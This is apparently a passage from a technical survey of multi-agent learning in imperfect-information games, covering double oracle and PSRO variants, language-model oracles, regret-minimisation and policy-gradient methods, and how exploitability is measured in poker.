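Fictitious play still seems to work when its best responses are imperfect. Heinrich and Silver ran the exact algorithm on the game tree and added noise to its best responses, so that each step had some probability of passing back the value of a random action instead of the best one. More noise gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried.

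### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, including the poor early ones. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game:

1. Give each player one starting policy.
2. Write down the payoffs for every pairing of the policies found so far. This table is the restricted game.
3. Solve the restricted game for an equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture of found policies.
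4. Compute each player's best response to the opponent's mixture, choosing from all the policies of the full game.
5. Add the responses and return to step 2. Stop when neither response earns more than the player's current mixture does.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, use reinforcement learning in step 4 and estimate the payoffs in step 2 from simulated games. PSRO also allows other ways of choosing the mixture in step 3. With equal weights it becomes a form of fictitious play, and with all the weight on the latest policy it becomes repeated best response. Variants of PSRO have produced strong agents for StarCraft and for Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the hidden-piece board game Stratego.

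In rock-paper-scissors, the loop runs as follows if both players start with rock.

| Round | Policies found | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | uniform | none earns more | 0 |

In round 2 the players abandon rock, because paper beats it and the restricted game does not yet contain scissors. In round 3 the restricted game is the whole game, so its solution is exact. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.022 after 900 rounds.

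The loop had to find every action here because the only equilibrium uses all three. It saves work in games where some equilibrium mixes only a few policies, and Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games have such an equilibrium.

### The gap the restricted game cannot show

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, split the full error into two parts. Let $\Pi_i$ be the set of policies that player $i$ has found so far. Then

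$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_i \max_{\pi_i'\in\Pi_i} u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}_{\text{gap within the restricted game}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \max_{\pi_i'\in\Pi_i} u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\Big]}_{\text{gap to undiscovered policies}}$$

The formula holds for two-player zero-sum games because the second sum adds back what the first leaves out. The method can compute the gap within the restricted game from its payoff table with very little computation, but measuring the gap to undiscovered policies requires an exact best response in the full game.

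In rounds 1 and 2 of the example, the gap within the restricted game is zero because the players have solved that game exactly. The whole NashConv of 2 comes from strategies they have not yet discovered. The gap within the restricted game is zero in every round of double oracle, so it is not evidence of progress.

The stopping rule in step 5 connects the restricted game to the full one, and it is only as reliable as the oracle. Suppose the learner in step 4 never discovers scissors. In round 2 it trains against an opponent who always plays paper and finds nothing better than a tie, so the loop ends. The players settle on always playing paper, which is as exploitable as any policy in the game, but the record of the run looks the same as if it had converged.

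Bighashdel and colleagues give a theorem that bounds this error. If every response falls short of the true best response by at most $\varepsilon$, the loop ends at a policy pair where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy. The theorem is of limited use in a large game, where nobody knows $\varepsilon$ because finding it would require the exact best response that the learner replaced.

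Their own experiments show how a weak oracle can stall a run. Ordinary PSRO trains each player's response on a separate set of games. They recorded one set of games under the current mixtures and trained both players' responses on it, which halves the number of games needed. In Kuhn poker this worked almost as well as PSRO. In Leduc poker, exploitability stopped falling at a higher level than with PSRO, because the recorded games contained too few of the unusual moves that a better response would make.

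Most of the loss disappeared when the players mixed in the moves of the responses under training, with probability 0.5, during recording. Exact NashConv in Leduc then came close to that of PSRO after 100 rounds, with one million practice games in total instead of two million. Training the responses separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and took about 10% more games. Another version of the theorem covers this kind of exploration, but it adds an error of $2R\delta$, where $R$ is the range of the payoffs and $\delta$ the probability of exploring. At $\delta = 0.5$ this error equals the whole range, so the best setting has no guarantee.

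### Rounds that make things worse

The exploitability of the restricted equilibrium can also rise between rounds. Users of PSRO usually stop a large run long before the loop ends by itself, so they may stop just after a rise. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with three actions per player in which one round of double oracle raises NashConv from 2 to 4. In a larger version with nine actions, exploitability rises in every round except the last.

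The problem is the choice of mixture. In round 2 of rock-paper-scissors, the players have only rock and paper. The restricted equilibrium is to always play paper, which has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds would reduce the exploitability to 1/3, since paper and scissors would each win 1/3 against that mixture. Solving the restricted game doesn't find this safer mixture because no opponent in it can play scissors.

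McAleer and colleagues therefore solve a different game for each player, in which that player chooses among the policies found so far and the opponent may use any policy. The player's solution is the least exploitable mixture of those policies. Adding a policy only gives the player more choices, so the worst case never gets worse. In their three-action game, this method, anytime double oracle, lowers NashConv from 2 to 4/3 in the round where ordinary double oracle raises it to 4.

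The method can stall when best responses tie. Against a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper, paper and scissors are equally good responses. If the oracle returns paper, which the players already have, the mixture doesn't change and exploitability stays at 1/3 permanently. To avoid this, the oracle has to return a new policy whenever there is a tie, but McAleer and colleagues note that a learned oracle may not do so.

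Finding the least exploitable mixture also takes many best responses per round. For large games, anytime PSRO instead trains one response continuously while a regret-minimising rule adjusts the mixture against it, which gives up the guarantee. In Leduc poker, with Q-learning as the oracle, its exploitability fell more steadily than PSRO's and ended lower. Both methods still finished with far higher exploitability than CFR reaches in that game, so a better mixture did not make up for approximate best responses.

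*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2022) adds a randomised policy to the set along with the usual best response. A best response can always be deterministic, so in a large game like rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium uses every action equally, PSRO has to add all the actions one by one. A single randomised policy could cover them in one step. The method produces this policy by training it against the opponent's best response and averaging it over the course of training. In many of the paper's test games, it converged in a few rounds.

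### How many rounds can it take?

Double oracle always ends, because each round before the last adds at least one new deterministic policy and there are finitely many. But that finite number is enormous, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the algorithm may need to add a large share of these policies.

The main example is a game in which both players name a number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name $n-1$, so a single policy per player would be enough. But if both players have found only the numbers up to $m$, the restricted equilibrium is to name $m$. The best response is then $m+1$, which wins two points, while any larger number wins only one. Each round therefore raises the highest number found by one, and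 the best response still wins two points in the round that finds $n-1$.

If the players write their numbers as $k$ binary digits, without seeing each other's digits, then $n = 2^k$, but the number of states in a compact description of the game grows only in proportion to $k$. With 20 digits and random starting numbers, double oracle takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. Ties never occur in the restricted equilibria or the best responses, so no tie-breaking rule can help.

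The result is weaker for the game trees that CFR and the tree walk use. The number game has $4^k$ endings when written as a tree, so $2^k$ rounds is only the square root of the tree's size. Zhang and Sandholm have an exponential bound for trees, but it assumes an unfavourable starting point and that every tie goes the wrong way. They note that in practice strong policies usually need only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. They also mention variants of double oracle that extend the restricted game within the tree and finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the tree's size.

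### Comparing runs

Two versions of PSRO can find different policies, mix them differently, or both, and a plot of exploitability against rounds does not separate these effects. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give an example with three actions. Action A loses 0.1 to B and 3 to C, and B wins 2 from C. Both players start with A, and the best response to A is C, so double oracle and fictitious play both have A and C in the second round.

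Double oracle now always plays C, which loses 2 to B. Fictitious play uses A and C equally often and loses at most 1.5, so it is less exploitable at this point, although both methods have found the same policies. In the next round, double oracle adds B and reaches the equilibrium, which is always to play B. The best response to fictitious play's mixture is C again, so fictitious play adds no new policy.

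Wang, Ma and Wellman therefore recommend scoring every method's set of policies with the same rule for choosing the mixture. They found that much earlier work on PSRO, and the code published with OpenSpiel, scored each method with its own rule. They prefer the least exploitable mixture, which anytime double oracle plays. In the example, it has an exploitability of about 1.22 for both methods in the second round. Under this rule, exploitability never rises as the set grows, and it reaches zero exactly when the set contains the policies of an equilibrium. The disadvantage is that finding the mixture requires repeatedly computing best responses in the full game.

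### Language models as oracles

The oracle can also be a language model that writes programs, rather than a neural network that learns by playing. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each response in Python. The prompt contains the rules, the required program format, and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a summary of it in words. The rest of the loop is the same as in PSRO and runs for 20 rounds.

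In the simplest of the three versions compared, the model writes one program and the loop accepts it. In another, a program that loses to the current mixture goes back to the model with its score, up to ten times. The strongest version uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and an automatic score determines which ones are developed further.

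The test games were 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc poker, in which a program can remember earlier play and adapt to it. The table shows the average loss per match to the most damaging opponent in a fixed set. For the two simpler versions, the prompt described the opponents in words.

| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors, 43 opponents | Leduc poker, 3 opponents |
|---|---|---|
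| Language model, one attempt | 67 ± 26 | 19.6 ± 2.1 |
| Language model, up to ten revisions | 32 ± 12 | 9.8 ± 3.0 |
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 25 ± 20 | 4.4 ± 0.6 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 423 ± 28 | 58.4 ± 3.3 |

Better oracles led to smaller losses, although the margins of error of the two stronger versions overlap in rock-paper-scissors. Leaving information about the opponents out of the prompt greatly increased the worst loss in rock-paper-scissors, to 614.

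Hennes and colleagues call this figure exploitability within the population, which is only a lower bound on exploitability. In Leduc poker the three opponents were a player who always calls, one who always folds, and a near-equilibrium policy from CFR+. The worst losses always came against the CFR+ policy. Nobody has computed a best response to these programs. It would have to account for everything they remember over 100 hands, which makes the game far larger than a single hand of Leduc. One advantage of the programs over networks is that people can read them. One of the Leduc programs estimates how often its opponent folds and uses the estimate to calculate the value of a raise, so it bluffs constantly against the player who always folds.

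### Redesigning the solver

Two other projects from 2026 keep the same oracle but change how the solver weights policies. In large games, people rarely solve the restricted game from scratch in each round. Instead, they adjust the weights slightly after each round of play, increasing those of policies that did well. An earlier method, online double oracle, resets all weights to be equal whenever a new policy is added, discarding everything the solver has learned.

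*Virtual Double Oracle* gives each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This takes one calculation, the new policy's payoff against the opponent's average policy so far. If two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have earned 3, the player uses them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time, whereas a reset would give each 1/3. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki prove a faster rate than the known one for online double oracle, provided that new policies do not get too large a share of play when they are added. The proof bounds only the gap within the final set of policies.

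With exact best responses in Kuhn poker, the equilibrium of the policies found by the new method reached an exploitability of about zero after roughly 20 oracle calls, compared with 55 for the resetting method. The oracle was then made to pick a random action at 10% of information sets, to imitate learned responses. With this noisy oracle, the new method had higher exploitability than resetting in Leduc poker and in Goofspiel, a bidding game played with cards. Its reconstructed weights relied too heavily on early, noisy responses. Dividing the influence of the past by 50, which comes close to a reset, did best in both games.

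Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to search for new versions of CFR and PSRO, starting from working code for CFR+ and for PSRO with equal weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the parts that accumulate regrets, choose policies and weight averages. Each candidate's score was the negative of its exact exploitability in four small games, after 1,000 iterations of CFR or 100 rounds of PSRO. The team then tested the winners on 14 more games, including some with three or four players.

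The best CFR variant had the lowest exploitability of all the solvers compared on 15 of the 18 games, and the best PSRO variant on 12. Removing the CFR variant's rule that starts averaging only after iteration 500 typically raised exploitability about a hundredfold on the 14 new games. Removing its rule that reacts to how much regrets fluctuate raised exploitability about sevenfold on the four games used in the search but only 7% on the new ones, so that rule was largely tuned to the search games. A simpler version with only three of the ideas did worse on the search games but about a quarter better on the new ones.

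The winning rules also depend on how long the runs were. Starting the average at iteration 500 makes sense for a run of 1,000 iterations, but a run that stops at 400 has no average policy. The comparisons come from a single run of the search, on games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. The PSRO experiments used an exact best response as the oracle and payoff tables without sampling error, so they do not show how the new solvers would perform with a learned oracle.

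## Which deep learning methods are least exploitable when measured exactly?

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and PSRO both run a learning algorithm inside a procedure from game theory, because simply training the algorithm against itself and keeping the resulting policy can go badly wrong in imperfect-information games. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent favours rock, its copy learns to favour paper, and the two then drift to scissors and back to rock. Methods that learn action values and pick the best action cannot represent a mixed policy, so they cannot reach the equilibrium of this game. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, can represent one, but in self-play they generally cycle or diverge.

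Rudolph and colleagues found that ordinary policy-gradient methods, the kind people use for single-agent problems, produced the least exploitable policies. They trained seven algorithms on the five games of exp-a-spiel and measured exploitability exactly. For about a decade, most researchers had believed that deep learning in such games needed help from fictitious play, double oracle or CFR, and the study, first posted in February 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026, tested that belief.

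### Regret minimisation with networks

Deep CFR (Brown et al., 2019) replaces CFR's table of regrets with a neural network. In each iteration, it plays through sampled parts of the game, stores the regrets it finds, and trains the network from scratch to predict the total regrets. A second network learns the average policy from stored past policies.

The original version uses external sampling, which isn't possible for a learner that can only play whole games. The alternative, outcome sampling, divides each result by the probability of having sampled the path to that decision. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a player who explores at random chooses among nine cells, then eight, then seven, so a regret at the next decision is multiplied by 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 from those three moves alone. A regret at the first decision has no such factor, and networks learn poorly from targets that vary so much.

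DREAM (2020) reduces the noise by comparing each sampled result with a learned estimate of the action's value. ESCHER (2023) avoids the division. It computes regrets from a learned value for each history, and the player whose regrets it is updating explores with a fixed policy. All the regrets at an information set are then scaled by the same factor, which doesn't affect regret matching. However, the exploring policy is uniformly random, so it seldom reaches the positions that matter between good players.

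### Policy gradients with a magnet

In 2021 Perolat and colleagues proposed a different cure for cycling: penalise the policy for straying from a reference policy. Their approach led to R-NaD, which learned the board game Stratego, and to magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023. At each information set, MMD replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

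Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, and the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The term in $q$ favours actions with higher values. The term in $\alpha$ pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, which is usually uniform. The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a larger $\eta$ allows larger steps.

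Rock-paper-scissors shows why the magnet is needed. Let both players use the same policy, close to uniform, and let the magnet be uniform. A short calculation shows that one update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and no magnet ($\alpha = 0$), this factor is 1.04, so the policy spirals outwards by 4% per step. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 0.95, so the policy spirals inwards. Because the policy itself converges, the system does not need to store an average or mixture of policies, or train another network to imitate it, whereas NFSP, PSRO and the CFR family do.

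The magnet also changes where the policy settles. Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the update gives $\pi(a) \propto \rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. With a uniform magnet, if one action earns 0.1 less than another, the policy plays it about one seventh as often when $\alpha = 0.05$ and 61% as often when $\alpha = 0.2$, although an equilibrium would never play it. A strong magnet steadies learning but leaves the policy further from equilibrium. One solution is to weaken the magnet during training. R-NaD instead moves its reference policy periodically.

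PPO, the most widely used policy-gradient method, does much the same thing more crudely. It limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability, and it adds an entropy bonus that rewards randomness. When the magnet is uniform, the $\alpha$ term is also an entropy bonus, up to a constant. PPG alternates PPO updates with phases that improve the value estimates while penalizing changes to the policy.

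Sokota and colleagues found that MMD did about as well as CFR when both used tables. Rudolph and colleagues reasoned that if MMD works, PPO and PPG should too, given suitable settings. They called this the policy gradient hypothesis and compared these three "generic" methods with NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD.

### Seven thousand runs

A comparison like this depends on tuning, especially when the experimenters expect one side to lose. Every algorithm therefore received the same treatment:

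1. For each of the 35 pairs of algorithm and game, they drew 50 random settings. In most cases this meant multiplying each default value by a power of two between 1/8 and 8.
2. They trained each setting three times from different random seeds, for 10 million steps each, which makes 5,250 runs.
3. They took the five settings with the lowest average exploitability and trained each one again with ten fresh seeds, which adds 1,750 runs.

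The best of 50 settings probably scored well partly by luck, and rerunning it with fresh seeds removes that advantage. All seven algorithms used a network with three layers of 512 units. The experiment took more than 345,000 processor hours.

Ten million steps is a small budget for these games. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27.3 million information sets, so an agent cannot visit them all and has to generalise from the ones it has seen. In Leduc poker, the same budget would allow more than 10,000 visits per information set on average.

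### Results by game

MMD, PPO and PPG had the lowest exploitability and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did badly in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and in both abrupt games.

PSRO's one partial success was in Dark Hex, where several settings reached an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others. This may be because the first player can force a win with a deterministic policy, which lists the cells to try in order for each situation. Any pair of policies in which the first player uses such a winning policy is an equilibrium. PSRO builds its mixtures from deterministic best responses, so one lucky response is enough. In the other games, it would need to find many policies and mix them well.

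Most PSRO runs ended far from an equilibrium. The median exploitability over the 50 settings was 1 in both versions of Dark Hex and 0.99 in both versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where 1 means that a best response wins every game from either seat. PSRO did worse when Rudolph and colleagues trained each response for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000. In Dark Hex, the exploitability of the best tenth of settings rose from 0.72 to 0.97, perhaps because longer training allows fewer rounds within the same number of steps.

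They also played the best policies against each other. The table shows MMD's average score per game, with seats alternating and a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
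| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

PPO and PPG won almost the same amounts. No result among the three generic methods exceeded 0.03 per game. Liar's Dice has no draws, so MMD's 0.49 against PSRO means it won about 75% of games, and its 0.09 against NFSP means it won about 55%.

An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the four board games, included a near-equilibrium policy from discounted CFR in these matches. The generic methods usually won more from PSRO than that policy did. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus may explain this, because it keeps an agent practising replies to moves that a perfect opponent would never make. An ordinary equilibrium policy can play badly after such moves without becoming exploitable, and PSRO's agents presumably make such moves often.

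### The solver baseline

The same software includes table-based solvers, which show how low exploitability can go. The table gives their exploitability after 512 iterations.

| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

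(In ordinary Dark Hex, all the solvers fell below 0.000001. The formula in the appendix adds the two best-response values without halving, so the figures may be on the NashConv scale. A factor of two would change little here.)

The learned policies are much further from equilibrium. To check their MMD code, Rudolph and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a trained opponent attacks the finished policy. The opponent won about 0.14 per game in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, and a perfect opponent would win at least as much. This is a few hundred times the exploitability of discounted CFR. Tuning may narrow the gap, but where a solver can run, it is still the better way to find an equilibrium. The learned methods have the advantage of needing only 10 million steps of experience, while the solver has to cover the whole game in each iteration.

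The fictitious play column also helps explain NFSP's poor results in these games. Even with exact best responses, fictitious play still has an exploitability between 0.10 and 0.29 after 512 rounds, and NFSP is a neural version with imperfect best responses and a limited budget.

### Why earlier comparisons missed it

Many earlier papers included PPO, usually as a weak baseline. One reason for its weak results is the size of the entropy bonus. Seven popular software libraries set its coefficient between 0 and 0.01 by default, whereas the values that worked best in this study were between 0.05 and 0.2. Rudolph and colleagues estimated how much each setting contributed to the outcome, and the entropy coefficient was the most important for PPO in all five games. Anyone who ran PPO with the defaults would have seen the cycling that the theory predicts and had no reason to suspect the settings.

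The usual test games also made this result hard to see. The paper lists 24 earlier works on deep learning for these games, and 18 of them report exact exploitability in Leduc poker. Doing well in Leduc requires learning very precise probabilities at a few hundred recurring decisions. In a large game, an agent has to play reasonably at millions of decisions it has never seen, and an algorithm can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. For larger games, researchers relied on matches between agents. The results can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which makes it hard to tell which setting is better.

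Exact measurement removed this obstacle. Measuring the final policies of all 7,000 runs takes about a week on one machine, at 90 seconds each, which is a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train them. Researchers could therefore tune each method directly for low exploitability, which had not been practical in games of this size.

### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues write that their results "unambiguously support" the hypothesis, but stress that they have not established it. Four of the five games are similar, with hidden moves on a 3×3 board, no dice or cards, and a payoff only at the end. Liar's Dice, which the later version added, is the only game that involves chance. The ranking of the algorithms varies among these five games, so it could well change in poker, where payoffs range from one chip to a whole stack.

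The study also tested only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, and for NFSP and PSRO it used the original version. Dozens of variants exist, including those from the previous section that add randomised policies or choose safer mixtures. The study shows that the most familiar versions lose to a well-tuned PPO, but not whether the best versions would.

The training budget also limits the comparison. In preliminary experiments, every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps, so a method that starts slowly might overtake the others in a longer run.

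Giving each method the same number of trials also did not make the comparison even, because the search covered only a limited range around each starting value. The generic methods started with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, a choice inspired by earlier work on MMD that had used two of the same five games. The starting values for NFSP came from an OpenSpiel example for Leduc poker. If NFSP needs very different settings in large games, the search might not have reached them. This objection does not explain ESCHER's weak results, because its main starting values came from its developers' experiments on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger version of Dark Hex.

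### Newer policy-gradient methods

Fan and Farina's work is the closest to a replication of the original study, although Farina co-wrote both papers. They trained two forms of PPO, MMD and PPG on Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games, with about 4.1 million games per run, and obtained lower exploitability than the original study reported. Their own method, VRPO, was more than 15% less exploitable than any of these baselines and used about 5% more computation. They did not test NFSP, PSRO or a CFR method, so their results help compare policy-gradient methods but don't show whether the other methods could match them.

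VRPO corrects a weakness in PPO's usual advantage estimator that matters more in games with hidden information. Policy-gradient methods need to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies shows heads and player 2, without seeing it, chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Player 1 wins one point if the coins match and loses one otherwise. Heads is worth exactly 0, the same as the average, so its advantage is 0. But PPO's usual estimator follows the sampled game to its end, so it can return +1 or −1 depending on player 2's choice, even if the learned value of every position is perfect.

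This noise can fade in a game without hidden information as the players settle on a single best move, but in a game with hidden information the players still randomize at equilibrium, so the noise remains. VRPO learns a value for each action, rather than for each position, and averages over the probabilities of the later moves. Once the learned values are right, the estimate in the example is exactly 0.

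*EMAgnet* (2026) replaces the uniform magnet with a moving average of the network's own past weights, so the magnet follows the policy as it improves. According to *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, this does better than an entropy bonus on the standard test games. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses PPO with a uniform magnet and PPO with a moving one as its base solvers. Regularised PPO went from a weak baseline to a common starting point within about a year of the first posting.

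### Newer regret methods

*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the faster variants of CFR to neural networks. This is difficult because CFR+ and discounted CFR change the running total of regrets after every iteration. Deep CFR trains its network on regrets from all past iterations at once, and a memory of separate regrets cannot reproduce those changes.

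They solve this by starting each network from the previous one. The training target is the previous network's total, with negative values set to zero and positive ones discounted, plus the new results from the current iteration. They also train on advantages instead of counterfactual regrets. A counterfactual regret includes the probability that the opponent and chance lead to a given point in the game, which can be tiny in a long game. An advantage leaves this factor out and so stays on the scale of the payoffs. A learned value function reduces sampling noise, as in DREAM.

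Exploitability fell faster with Xu and colleagues' two new methods than with DREAM or outcome-sampling Deep CFR in most of eight test games. They also ran 20,000 matches of flop hold'em, a shortened form of poker, against five scripted opponents. Deep CFR lost 7.8 chips on average and DREAM lost 2.0, while the two new methods won 11.6 and 11.3.

Policy gradients did badly in these experiments, which seems to be a contradiction. The two methods tested, both from 2018, reached an exploitability of 0.01 in Kuhn poker but performed poorly in more complex games. However, each algorithm used the same settings for all the games, mostly copied from earlier papers, and the comparison left out PPO, MMD and ESCHER. The paper shows that discounting and clipping improve neural CFR, but not how the improved methods compare with a policy-gradient method that has a tuned entropy bonus.

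## How is exploitability estimated in games too large for an exact answer?

Computing an exact best response is infeasible in no-limit hold'em and Go, but researchers can build an opponent and have it play many games against a fixed policy. The opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, as in the matches against Cepheus. The opponent can be a neural network, a short program or a person, as long as it follows the rules and doesn't see hidden cards. The result is called approximate exploitability, and an opponent built for this purpose is called an exploiter.

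An exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability. If an exploiter wins 500 mbb/g over enough hands to rule out luck, the policy is exploitable by at least that much. If it wins nothing, someone may still find a better exploiter. A losing exploiter is even less informative, because a copy of the policy would break even against it, which already gives a lower bound of zero. A negative result therefore reflects the exploiter's weakness rather than the policy's strength.

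### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised an exploiter for no-limit hold'em that needs no training. Their local best response knows how often the tested policy takes each action with each hand, but not which hand the opponent holds. It plays as follows:

1. At the start, treat all the hands the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each action by the opponent, multiply the probability of each hand by how often the policy takes that action with it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
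2. Find the chance $w$ of winning if the remaining cards came out with no more betting.
3. For each bet size $b$ under consideration, find the chance $f$ that the opponent folds, and the chance $w'$ of beating the hands that stay in.
4. Take the action with the highest value, or fold (worth 0) if no action has a positive value.

If the pot is $P$ and calling costs $c$, the values are

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)\,c$$

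$$U(\text{bet } b) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\big]$$

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and the exploiter's hand beats half of the hands the opponent may hold. Checking is worth 5 big blinds. If the opponent answers a bet of 10 by folding 80% of the weaker hands and none of the stronger ones, the fold probability is $f = 0.4$ and the exploiter beats a fraction $w' = 1/6$ of the remaining hands. The bet is then worth 1, so the exploiter checks. If the opponent also folds half of the stronger hands, $f$ rises to 0.65 and the bet is worth 6. The exploiter then bets and gains 1 more on average than by checking, because the opponent folds too much.

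The method looks one action ahead and assumes that both players check or call from then on. This assumption is usually false, but that only makes the exploiter play worse, so the bound remains valid. The method is fast enough to use on programs that solve endgames during play. If such a program computes its strategy for all hands at once, testing it with $n$ bet sizes takes roughly $n+1$ times as long as playing against it.

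Lisý and Bowling first tested local best response on a player who always calls. The exact best response to this player waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything if its chance of winning is above one half. It does this on half of the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so with stacks of 200 big blinds it earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance passed one half, even when later cards would have brought that chance back below one half. When they made it check and call through the first two of the four betting rounds, it earned 49.

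### Poker programs under test

They then tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. The table shows how much local best response won in mbb/g, with 95% margins of error from about 40 to 250. It includes two programs that do not group similar hands together. One of these, Full Cards, is a test program that plays with smaller stacks of 100 big blinds, and its strategy includes only pot-sized and all-in bets. The figures for DeepStack come from *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

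| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, after two rounds of checking and calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/g in at least one setting, which is more than four times the 750 mbb/g a player loses by folding every hand. The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 mbb/g of each other.

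Most of the losses seem to come from grouping similar hands, which makes the programs play some hands the same way when they should be played differently. These programs have almost always computed responses to pot-sized and all-in bets, so they did not have to approximate a reply to an unfamiliar bet, yet they still lost between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb/g.

The bound depends heavily on the exploiter's settings. Local best response won only 763 mbb/g from Slumbot when it could use 56 bet sizes from the first round, compared with 3,763 when it could use them only from the third. The greedy exploiter places large bets before it has learned much about the opponent's hand, or drives the opponent to fold while the pot is still small. More options can therefore reduce the bound, although they could never make a true best response do worse.

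DeepStack beat local best response in every setting. One setting concentrated on the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on neural networks to estimate what happens later. Local best response lost 602 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g) in that setting. Moravčík and colleagues wrote that this does not prove DeepStack flawless, but that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

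The Full Cards row shows that their caution was justified. When the exploiter could use only the bets covered by the program's strategy, it lost 536 mbb/g, although Lisý and Bowling found that an exact best response with the same bets wins 90. With bets that the strategy did not cover, the exploiter won 2,403. The results from the first two settings alone would have looked much like DeepStack's.

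Local best response is still used, but its results are sometimes uninformative. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a no-limit hold'em policy by self-play for four days. Over 900,000 hands, it was about level with a recent version of Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb per hand. Local best response lost 1,623 ± 159 mbb per hand to the policy, whereas folding every hand would have lost only 750. The method therefore plays very badly against this policy, presumably because it assumes that nobody will bet again, and its result doesn't show whether the policy's exploitability is low or very high.

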